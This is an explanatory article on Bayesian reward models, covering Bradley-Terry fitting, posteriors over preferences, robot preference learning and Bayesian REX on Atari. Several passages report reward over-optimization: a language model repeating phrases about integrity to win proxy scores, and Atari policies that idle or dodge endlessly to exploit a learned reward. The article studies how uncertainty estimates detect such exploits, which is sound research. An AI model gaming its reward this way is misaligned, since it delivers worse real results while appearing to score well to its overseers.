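# Bayesian preference learning for steerable reward models

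## What does it mean to learn a reward model in a Bayesian way?

Bayesian preference learning infers what people prefer from the choices they make. It produces a probability distribution over the preferences that could explain those choices, while most other methods return one best estimate. The approach has roots in statistics and in work on robots and game-playing agents, and researchers now apply it to the reward models used to train large language models. A reward model, in practice a neural network, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to represent how much people would prefer that answer.

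An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. Two answers can both score 2.3 even if thousands of labelled comparisons support one score and almost none support the other. The scores are also the same for every user, whatever their preferences. A Bayesian reward model can in principle address both problems because it learns a distribution. The width of the distribution represents uncertainty about the score, and Bayes' rule provides a way to update the distribution using a few new comparisons from a particular user.

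### From labelled pairs to a trained language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as a pipeline with three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Lambert says RLHF is mainly used to teach style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

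A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer is a polite apology with a new date, while the other suggests pleading busyness and adds that professors have to deal with it. A labeller marks the polite answer as better, and the prompt and the two ranked answers form one data point. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the network's last internal state into a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

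There are two common ways to use the scores. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, which leaves the language model itself untouched. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Either way the resulting distribution of answers, π, moves away from the one the language model started with, π₀, and the usual measure of how far it has moved is the KL divergence:

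KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)], summed over all answers y.

The sum is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely give. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula for the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and about 10 for n = 60,000. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) notes that later work showed this formula gives an upper bound rather than an exact value. In reinforcement learning, developers maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

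That leash is there because the reward model is imperfect. Reward over-optimization means raising its score so far that true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, which they used to train smaller "proxy" models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Under best-of-n sampling, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimizing beyond that point lowers the gold score.

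The resulting text can be rather crude. Yang and colleagues show an answer from a language model they had trained too long against a proxy. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the model keeps repeating phrases about ensuring integrity and quality. The proxy scored the answer at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence one can safely allow grows only with that logarithm. All of these experiments measure the distance between a proxy and another model, so they cannot reveal the gold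 model's own flaws.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its missing constant

Fitting a reward model requires some rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1.1 gives three in four, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 percent. Zeng and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that a person perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, their difference follows the logistic distribution, which gives the formula.

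Maximum likelihood then chooses the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice this means minimizing the sum, over all labelled pairs, of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred answer's reward rises above the other's. If four people compare the same two answers and three choose A, the loss for those four labels is smallest when σ of the gap (A's reward minus the other answer's) equals 3/4, so the fitted gap is log 3, or about 1.1.

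The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the two answers' rewards, so adding 100 to both rewards changes neither. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since labellers compare only answers to the same prompt. No unique reward function therefore fits the data best. Zeng and colleagues point out that fixing the reward of a reference answer restores uniqueness, and Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the starting language model scored zero on average. The unit of reward is also a convention. Aouad and colleagues divide the gap by a noise scale, so doubling all rewards together with that scale leaves the probabilities unchanged.

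Comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave a constant in that prompt's rewards undetermined, which is harmless for most uses. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores within a prompt. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an optimum proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(x, y)/β), so a constant added to every reward cancels in normalization. But scores can't be compared across prompts, so a 5 for a recipe and a 3 for a poem are not evidence that people would like the recipe more. Raising all the rewards for a prompt together also leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so the comparisons cannot reduce uncertainty about the rewards' shared level. A wide spread in one answer's reward may therefore come entirely from the undetermined constant, and the spread of the difference between two answers' rewards is more useful.

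### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is the belief in each hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to sum to one gives the posterior, which is the belief in each hypothesis after seeing the data.

The simplest case is a single pair of answers, A and B, that several people compare. Let z be the unknown share of people who prefer A. A uniform prior treats every value of z between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This prior is Beta(1,1), where Beta(a,b) is the distribution with density proportional to z^(a−1)(1 − z)^(b−1). If three of four people prefer A, the likelihood is proportional to z³(1 − z), and combining it with the prior gives the posterior Beta(4,2). Updating adds the votes for A to a and the votes for B to b,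 so if 30 of 40 people prefer A, the uniform prior becomes Beta(31,11).

| Votes for A | Maximum likelihood | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | Beta(4,2) | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.75 | Beta(31,11) | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability that a person prefers A to B is 0.75 whether A wins three of four votes or 30 of 40. That number alone doesn't reflect the tenfold difference in evidence. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that most people prefer B is 19 percent after four votes and below one in a thousand after forty. The two methods differ more when the votes are unanimous. If A wins all four votes, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1, which implies an infinite reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, whereas the posterior is Beta(5,1), with a mean of 0.83.

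Bayesian learning requires somebody to choose a prior. A uniform prior acts like two imaginary votes, one for each side. A Beta(10,10) prior, which would suit someone who expects most pairs to be close, gives a mean of 0.54 for the three votes in four and 0.67 for the thirty in forty. So the prior matters most when there are few votes, which is also when the Bayesian answer differs most from the ordinary one. The width of the posterior is a reliable measure of uncertainty only if the assumptions behind it are sound.

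Real preference data are also much harder to work with than this example. Most pairs receive a single label, and the network has to generalize from one pair to another, such as from late assignments to late rent. A posterior over millions of weights has no simple formula like the Beta rule, so researchers have to approximate it, and much of the work in this field is about how to do that.

### Uncertainty that more data can and cannot remove

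Suppose a new person is about to compare A with B. Their choice is uncertain for two reasons. The share z is not known exactly, and even if it were exactly 0.75, one person in four would still choose B. Uncertainty from lack of data is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. The variation that no amount of data would remove is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it includes both disagreement among people and a single person's inconsistent choices.

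Both kinds of uncertainty can be calculated in the Beta example. If a vote for A is coded as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the variance of the next vote is the sum of an aleatoric part, the average of z(1 − z) over the posterior, and an epistemic part, the variance of z itself. After four votes, the aleatoric part is 0.190 and the epistemic part is 0.032. After forty, the aleatoric part is almost unchanged at 0.189, while the epistemic part has fallen to 0.0045, about a seventh of its earlier value.

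An ordinary reward model cannot distinguish a lack of evidence from strong evidence of a tie. If two answers have equal rewards, the Bradley-Terry probability is 0.5, whether nobody has compared anything like them or a hundred people have and split evenly. As Beta distributions, complete ignorance is Beta(1,1) and a well-documented tie is something like Beta(50,50). Both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.29 and 0.05. Collecting one label per pair makes the problem worse because a preference of 0.51 and one of 0.99 end up as the same hard label, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

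Over-optimization is mostly a matter of epistemic uncertainty. Gao and colleagues labelled their pairs without noise, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner, and still saw over-optimization, so inconsistent labellers cannot have caused it. The proxies had seen limited data. They were also smaller than the gold model, so some of their error may have come from being unable to match it, which a posterior over their weights would not necessarily reveal. Aouad and colleagues instead drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that 33.6 percent of their 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, and found the same growth with data, though with a slightly looser fit. This noise is aleatoric, and averaging can remove it, within reason, but not errors in regions that no comparison covers. Best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning will tend to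 find those errors, because both favour high scores whether or not they are correct.

### Why a fixed reward model is not steerable

A steerable reward model lets a user or developer change its judgements at the time of use, without retraining its weights. Here we consider steering with a few labelled pairs that show the wanted preference, called steering comparisons.

Suppose someone writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Lambert compares two replies. The blunt one tells them to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges that this is stressful, suggests a single run-through, and tells them it is fine to rest. Some people find the warm reply kind, while others find it cloying and prefer the blunt one. Say that 70 percent of labellers prefer the warm reply. A well-fitted Bradley-Terry model then sets its reward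 0.85 above that of the blunt reply, and best-of-n sampling picks the warm reply for everybody, including the 30 percent who would have chosen the blunt one. More labels of the same kind only make the 0.85 estimate more precise. The reward is a function of the prompt and the answer, with no term for the person asking.

The averaged preferences can also carry over to prompts unlike the ones they came from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if the winning answers in a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, training may raise the weight of detail and politeness everywhere, even for prompts where neither matters.

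*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) reports a test of two released, ordinary reward models with steering comparisons pasted into their prompts. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs for which the better answer is known, accuracy fell from 70.2 to 67.8 percent for one model and from 68.2 to 64.9 percent for the other when 64 comparisons preceded the question. The benchmark tests fairly conventional judgements, which such models have already learned, so they had little to gain from more examples. The result is therefore better evidence that extra comparisons distract a model not trained to use them than that such a model could never follow an unusual taste. But it gives no reason to expect that an ordinary reward model can be steered without such training.

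### What the distribution is over

Papers use the term "Bayesian reward model" for methods that put distributions over quite different things, and that choice largely determines what a model can do.

One option is to learn a distribution over the reward model's weights. Given all the comparisons in the training set, the posterior assigns high probability to every setting of the weights that explains them reasonably well. Those settings agree on the reward for an answer close to the training data, but they may well disagree about the babble about integrity and quality. A developer can be cautious by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows with the disagreement. Yang and colleagues do this with a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian distribution centred on the fitted weights. As Hahami and colleagues stress, the penalty helps only if the disagreement tracks true epistemic uncertainty.

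Such a posterior is of little use for steering. In the Beta example, forty votes gave Beta(31,11). If a newcomer who prefers B every time adds four votes, the posterior becomes Beta(31,15) and its mean falls from 0.74 to 0.67, which still clearly favors A. That is correct if the newcomer's votes are four more draws from the same crowd, but it doesn't help the newcomer. With 100,000 comparisons already in the training set, four more would barely change the posterior.

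A distribution over one person's tastes avoids this. The developer trains the network on many people's comparisons and then fixes its weights, but gives the reward an extra input, a short list of numbers that describes the individual. The prior over those numbers reflects how tastes vary in the population, and a handful of the person's own comparisons turns it into a posterior. Other people's comparisons affect the result only through the network and the prior, so they don't outvote the person's own. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) takes this approach. In a model of the whole population, the 30 percent who want the blunt reply are irreducible variation, but once the model represents individuals, much of that variation becomes epistemic uncertainty, which one can reduce by asking the person a question or two.

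The distribution can also be directly over the probability that one particular answer beats another, given the steering comparisons in the prompt. Hong and colleagues' system, ICRM (Variational In-Context Reward Modeling), outputs a Beta distribution of this kind. Unlike the votes in the vote-counting example, steering comparisons usually concern other prompts and answers, so they can't be added to a tally for the pair being judged. A network has to learn how relevant they are to that pair. The benefit is that the comparisons can convey a policy on which requests to refuse or a standard of correctness in mathematics, as well as a person's preferences.

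A distribution over weights or tastes can be converted into a distribution over the outcome of a comparison by running each plausible value through the Bradley-Terry formula. But it is impossible to work backwards from a Beta distribution over a single outcome to the weights or tastes that produced it. A wide Beta distribution shows that the outcome is uncertain, but not whether the cause is a gap in the training data or a user's uninformative steering comparisons.

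## How did robotics and games infer rewards from comparisons?

Robotics researchers computed posteriors over rewards from people's choices several years before anyone did so for large language models. They used comparisons because people can often judge a robot's behaviour but can't demonstrate it. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of moving an arm with many joints and driving aggressively. It also notes that people struggle to put a number on how much reward an action deserves. Watching two simulated drives and picking one is much easier. Demonstrations can also mislead, even when they are easy to record. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively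 as they did.

### A reward made of known features

Sadigh and colleagues tried their method on simulated driving, and much of the later work kept both the task and the model. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as everything a car does over a few seconds. The designer starts by writing down features, which are functions that measure something about each moment of the trajectory. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used four for driving: how well the car keeps to the centre of a lane, how close it is to a target speed, whether it points along the road, and how well it avoids another car. Summing each feature over the trajectory ξ gives a short list of numbers, Φ(ξ), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

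R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + w_kΦ_k(ξ).

The features are the same for everyone, while the weights w describe one person. A nervous passenger has a large weight on avoiding the other car, and someone late for work has a large weight on speed. Learning the driving reward therefore means learning four numbers. Researchers commonly assume a linear reward because it keeps Bayesian inference tractable, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) note in *APReL*, which presents a software library for this kind of learning.

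In their version, Palan and colleagues use a uniform prior over all weight vectors w of length one or less. They limit the length because it determines how predictable the person is. Doubling every weight doubles every reward gap, and wider gaps make choices more consistent. Without the limit, if someone answered every question consistently, longer and longer vectors would explain the answers at least as well, and a uniform prior would give a posterior with an infinite total, which cannot be rescaled to one.

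The likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model with trajectories in place of answers. Let x be the difference in features, Φ(A) − Φ(B). The person picks A with probability σ(w · x), and Bayes' rule multiplies the current belief in each w by that probability:

p(w | A chosen) ∝ σ(w · x) p(w).

Suppose there are two features, speed and distance from the other car, and three equally likely candidates for w. The candidate (1,0) puts weight only on speed, (0,1) only on distance, and (0.7,0.7) on both equally. Drive A is one unit faster than drive B but keeps one unit less distance, so x = (1,−1). The person picks A.

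| Candidate w | Belief before | Reward gap w · x | Probability of picking A | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| (0,1) | 0.33 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| (0.7,0.7) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

One answer is weak evidence because the model allows for mistakes. Someone who cares only about distance would still pick A, the faster drive, about a quarter of the time. If the person picks A again when asked the same question, the beliefs become 0.62, 0.08 and 0.29.

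A comparison also provides information only about the trade-off it poses. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* treat the model as logistic regression on feature differences and give a Laplace approximation for its posterior. With a Gaussian prior whose variance is 1 in every direction, the single answer above reduces the variance along (1,−1), speed against distance, to about 0.69. The variance along (1,1) stays at exactly 1 because the question did not separate people who care a lot about both features from people who care little about either.

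With a continuum of weight vectors instead of three candidates, the sum that rescales the beliefs becomes an integral with no simple formula. A grid of 20 values per weight has 160,000 points for four features, which is manageable, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. In the simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, each step proposes a small random change to w and computes the ratio of the new posterior to the old one. The algorithm always accepts a proposal that raises the posterior, and accepts any other with probability equal to the ratio. In the example, it would accept a move from (1,0) to (0,1) with probability 0.18/0.49, or about 0.37, and would always accept the reverse move. The integral cancels in the ratio,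 so the algorithm never has to compute it.

The output is a long list of sampled weight vectors. To predict the person's next choice, one averages σ(w · x) over all the samples. Katz and colleagues used a variant called adaptive Metropolis and repeated the sampling after every answer.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

In a weighted sum, more of a feature is either always better or always worse, which describes many tastes poorly. If the features are the speed and angle of a golf shot, the best shot under any linear reward is as hard or soft as possible and as far left or right as possible. No w can represent the preference of somebody who wants the ball to land in the middle, and more answers will only concentrate the posterior on the linear reward that fits those answers least badly.

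*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Under a Gaussian process, the rewards at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a function called a kernel sets how strongly they are correlated. The paper builds its kernel from exp(−θ‖a − b‖²), where a and b are two feature vectors and θ controls how fast the correlation fades. With θ = 1, this expression is 0.37 for shots one unit apart and 0.02 for shots two units apart. A person's answer about one shot therefore changes the estimates for similar shots but has little effect on very different ones, where the uncertainty stays close to its prior level.

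Comparisons leave the additive constant in the reward undetermined, so Bıyık and colleagues pick an arbitrary reference point, fix its reward at zero, and adjust the kernel so that the prior variance is zero there and approaches one far away. The variance of a single reward therefore depends partly on the choice of reference point.

They use the cumulative normal distribution as the likelihood, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic function. Multiplying it by a Gaussian prior doesn't give a Gaussian posterior, so they use the Laplace approximation. They acknowledge that expectation propagation is more accurate, but it is slower, and the robot has to choose its next question while the person waits.

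An experiment tested the method with ten people and a robot arm that played a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. Without access to the scores or the target locations, the robot learned a reward over shot speed and angle from 15 comparisons per method. Five more random comparisons per person served as a test, and at the end people rated the shot that each method ranked best.

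| Reward model | Questions | Accuracy on test comparisons | Rating of best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | chosen to be informative | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Weighted sum | chosen to be informative | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | random | 0.62 | 5.1 |

Ten people with five test comparisons each give 50 predictions, so the gap in accuracy is 37 correct against 31. The ratings are more persuasive, but they come from a task on which the weighted sum was bound to struggle, since several targets were in the middle of the robot's range. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually matched it. An analyst who knows that more is always better would therefore waste comparisons by using the Gaussian process.

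A Gaussian process requires a lot of computation when there are many features, and somebody still has to choose the features. Katz and colleagues worked on choosing them. They suspected that their four driving features could not distinguish one driver's style from another's, so they added a fifth, computed by a small neural network trained separately for each person. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions that an algorithm picked for them, followed by 75 standard questions for testing. The learned feature improved test accuracy for 14 of the 15, by 2 to 21 percent. The exception was the driver whose choices the four original features already predicted best.

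Adding the fifth feature meant giving up the posterior. Gradient descent trained the network and readjusted all the weights, which produced a single best estimate of each driver's reward model. But the results also show that for some drivers the main error was in the list of features, and no posterior over the original four weights would have revealed it.

### Demonstrations as a prior

Learning from a uniform prior over weights is slow because each comparison provides at most one bit of information. A demonstration, here a recording of a person steering the robot, provides far more information but is less accurate. Remote controls for robot arms are clumsy and often have fewer degrees of freedom than the arm, so the recorded motion may differ noticeably from what the person wants.

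Palan and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons in DemPref. They assume a person with reward weights w produces a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(β w · Φ(ξ)), where a larger β means a more skilful demonstrator. The posterior over w from the demonstrations then serves as the prior for the comparisons.

The three candidates illustrate this with β = 1 and a single demonstration that has 0.2 units of speed and 0.8 units of distance. Multiplying the equal starting beliefs by exp(w · Φ) and rescaling gives 0.22 for (1,0), 0.41 for (0,1) and 0.37 for (0.7,0.7), which suggests a cautious driver. If the person then answers the earlier question by picking the faster drive, the beliefs become 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40. Perhaps the demonstration was cautious because the controls were hard to use at speed. The candidate that values both features is now the most probable, because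 the beliefs reflect both the demonstration and the comparison.

The probability of a demonstrated trajectory should include a normalizing constant, the sum of exp(β w · Φ) over every trajectory the person could have produced. Palan and colleagues leave this constant out of their update, even though it depends on w. As a result, on a road where every possible drive scores highly on lane-keeping, a demonstration would raise the belief in a large lane-keeping weight, although the driver had no way to score low. Comparisons don't have this problem because the person chooses between only two trajectories, and the logistic formula accounts for both.

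*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a theorem that the most efficient order is to start with demonstrations and follow them with actively chosen comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a longer treatment of DemPref, gives the intuition for this order. Demonstrations provide a broad but noisy picture of the reward and may miss some aspects of it entirely. A comparison can then target whatever is still ambiguous, but only once the learner has some idea of what that is.

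Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with 15 people and a Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints. Teaching the robot a reaching task took each person about 30 minutes. Participants rated the robot as better at learning what they wanted than one trained by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations alone, and they preferred to use DemPref. This supports adding comparisons to demonstrations. The evidence that demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed comes from simulations, in which DemPref learned considerably faster than a method that used only comparisons.

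### From hand-written features to Atari

A video game's input is a screen of pixels, and nobody can write down a short list of features that would work for every game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Agents learned Atari games and other tasks by maximizing that reward. The reward models in RLHF descend directly from this work. The method used neither hand-written features nor a posterior, and Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that it needed many answers from people while the agent was training.

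T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) followed in 2019 and removed the need for questions during training. It uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best to train a reward network by maximum likelihood, so that the better demonstration in each pair gets a higher total reward. An agent trained on this reward can outplay the best demonstration, because the reward captures what separates better play from worse and the agent can extend those improvements beyond the demonstrations. But T-REX still produces a single reward function, with no estimate of how reliable it is.

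Bayesian methods existed for learning from demonstrations, but they were far too slow for Atari. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning computes how probable the demonstrated actions would be if a given reward were the true one. This requires finding how well each possible action could turn out under that reward, which is a full reinforcement learning problem. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single posterior sample would take more than ten hours of training on a powerful graphics card, and a usable posterior needs thousands of samples.

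Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoided this by using rankings. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that one demonstration ranks above another using only the total reward of each, and adding up rewards requires no training. They called the method Bayesian REX, and Brown and colleagues developed it further a year later.

1. A neural network compresses four successive screen images into 64 numbers, the features φ(s) of that moment. The network learns to reconstruct the images, to predict the next state, to work out which action the player took, and to estimate how much time separates two moments. It also learns to predict the rankings, as in T-REX.
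2. The authors freeze the network. The reward of a moment becomes w · φ(s), where w is a vector of 64 weights with length one.
3. They run each demonstration through the network once, add up its features and store the totals.
4. A Metropolis random walk draws samples of w, using the stored totals to compute the likelihood of the rankings.

Sampling takes little compute because the network is frozen. If every proposal changed the whole network, each step of the walk would have to process every frame of every demonstration again. With frozen features and 12 demonstrations, a step takes 12 × 64 multiplications, and 200,000 steps take about 154 million. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on an ordinary laptop without using its graphics card.

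Bayesian REX is faster than the older Bayesian method, but it can learn less from each demonstration. Brown and colleagues compared the two on 100 small random grid worlds, where the older method is feasible. They gave the older method optimal demonstrations and gave Bayesian REX random ones with a ranking. With 30 demonstrations, both methods lost an average of 0.006 in reward relative to perfect behaviour. With two, Bayesian REX lost 1.78 and the older method lost 0.04, because two ranked demonstrations provide just one comparison. Bayesian REX learns from the contrast between good and bad behaviour, and it did worse throughout when both methods received only optimal demonstrations, even with random behaviour added as the losing side of each pair.

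### Results on five games

The Atari experiments used 12 demonstrations for each of five games. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents rather than people and were ranked by game score, which gives 66 pairs per game. The likelihood treats these pairs as separate judgements, although a single ordering of the 12 demonstrations implies all of them. The score and the number of lives were hidden from the learner. One agent was trained on the average reward across 200,000 posterior samples and another on the single most probable reward, and both were compared with the published results for T-REX.

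| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 |

Agents trained on the average reward beat the best demonstration in every game and T-REX in three of the five. In Enduro, a racing game, the average reward led to a score more than three times that of the most probable one, which is a good argument for keeping the whole posterior. (Two tables in the paper's appendix swap these two columns. A separate evaluation of the same Enduro agents, at 497 for the average reward and 134 for the most probable, agrees with the main table.)

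It is less clear that the posterior explains the advantage over T-REX, because Bayesian REX also trained its features on additional tasks and scaled the reward differently. An ensemble of five T-REX networks with different random starts scored at least as well as Bayesian REX in Beam Rider (5,925) and Space Invaders (1,165), though it scored zero in Seaquest. The rankings were also essential to learning the features. Without them, agents scored zero in Enduro and less than 200 in Beam Rider. The same 66 labels therefore shape the features and then determine the posterior over the weights, but the posterior's width reflects only uncertainty about the weights, not about the features.

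### A pessimistic estimate of performance

Brown and colleagues use the posterior mainly to evaluate policies, the rules that choose an agent's actions. They estimated Φ_π, the total features that policy π collects in an average game, from 100 games. The policy's expected return under one sampled reward is w · Φ_π, so one dot product per sample gives a distribution of possible returns. The 5th percentile of that distribution is a pessimistic estimate, which they call a high-confidence performance bound. If the model's assumptions hold, the true return is above this bound with 95 percent probability.

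In the driving example, the beliefs after the first answer were 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33. A reckless policy with features (3,−1) has returns of 3, −1 and 1.4 under the three candidates, which average 1.75 when weighted by those beliefs. A moderate policy with features (1,1) has returns of 1, 1 and 1.4, which average 1.13. The reckless policy has the higher average, but its 5th percentile is −1 because there is an 18 percent chance that the person cares only about distance. The moderate policy's 5th percentile is 1.

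Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether this bound could expose a policy that exploits the learned reward. In several Atari games, an agent that presses no buttons can survive until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. Adding a constant to the reward matters here, because a small positive reward per step adds up over a long game, and a policy that achieves nothing can end up with a very large total. They compared this idle policy with four policies, A to D, taken from successive stages of training on the real score, with D the most trained.

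| Game | Policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

The average return overrates the idle policy in three of the five games, and the bound clearly corrects this only in Beam Rider. There, the average makes idling look nearly twice as good as the best of the four policies, but the bound shows that idling is disastrous under some plausible rewards. In Breakout, the bound places idling below B, C and D but slightly above A, even though A scores a couple of points. The bound fails completely in Seaquest, where even the pessimistic estimate rates idling more than thirty times better than D. In Enduro and Space Invaders,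 the idle policy already has the lowest average, so no bound is necessary.

The authors fixed the Seaquest result by adding one ranked demonstration of idle play and sampling again, which lowered the bound for idling to −578. The frozen features were evidently enough to distinguish idling from playing, but the original demonstrations included no examples of idling, and a posterior ought to be wide when such examples are missing.

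Pessimism can also penalize good play. In Breakout, the agent trained on the most probable reward scored 401, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but its bound was −370. It was hitting upper rows of bricks that no demonstration had reached, so the rankings could not rule out that hitting them was bad. Adding one game from this agent, ranked above the original demonstrations, and one idle game, ranked below them, changed the agent's bound to 289 and the bound for idling to −13.5.

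In another Beam Rider test, the authors compared the first 2,000 steps of three policies. One came from an early version of Bayesian REX and had learned to dodge left and right between the enemies' lines of fire indefinitely. Its bound was 10.2, correctly the lowest of the three. But the bound was 38.1 for a policy trained on the learned reward and only 19.5 for one trained on the real score, although their actual scores were 649 and 2,135 respectively. Optimizing a policy against the learned reward appears to have produced behaviour whose reward is too high under most of the posterior, an example of reward over-optimization in a Bayesian model.

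Longer games can also distort comparisons between honest and dishonest play. One author recorded several styles of play in Space Invaders. The bound was higher for hiding behind a shelter, which scored nothing, than for shooting only some of the aliens, which scored 315, because the hiding player survived longer. When the authors cut every recording to 600 steps, the three styles that scored the most points also had the three highest bounds.

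Other ways of estimating uncertainty had different failings. Dropout, which switches off random weights to imitate a set of different networks, overrated the idle policy in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. The T-REX ensemble's bound for idling was lower than its bounds for policies A to D in all five games. But its bounds ordered those four policies poorly, and in Beam Rider it ranked D below A. Brown and colleagues limit their guarantee to cases in which the features are good, the random walk has explored the posterior properly and the rankings are accurate.

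### Why the posterior was so easy to compute

The driving posterior covers four weights and the Atari posterior covers 64. A random walk can explore spaces of that size within minutes, without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian. With the features fixed, its samples approach the exact posterior as the walk gets longer, which is true of few methods for large networks.

All the answers also came from one source, a single user in the robot studies and the game score in Atari. The update rule depends on this. Suppose two people share the robot in the driving example, one who cares only about speed and one who cares only about distance, and they give opposite answers to the same question. The beliefs become 0.31, 0.31 and 0.39. If each person answers the question ten times, the belief in (0.7,0.7) reaches 0.85. The posterior concentrates on a compromise that describes neither person, and further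 answers will concentrate it more.

The features stayed fixed while the walk explored the weights, so the posterior doesn't include uncertainty about whether those features are the right ones. A missing feature can matter considerably, since adding a fifth one raised accuracy by up to 21 percent for some drivers. The same calculation is possible for a language reward model, which also ends in a linear layer, but that layer usually has thousands of weights, and the features beneath it normally change throughout training.

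## How can a language reward model be uncertain about its own weights?

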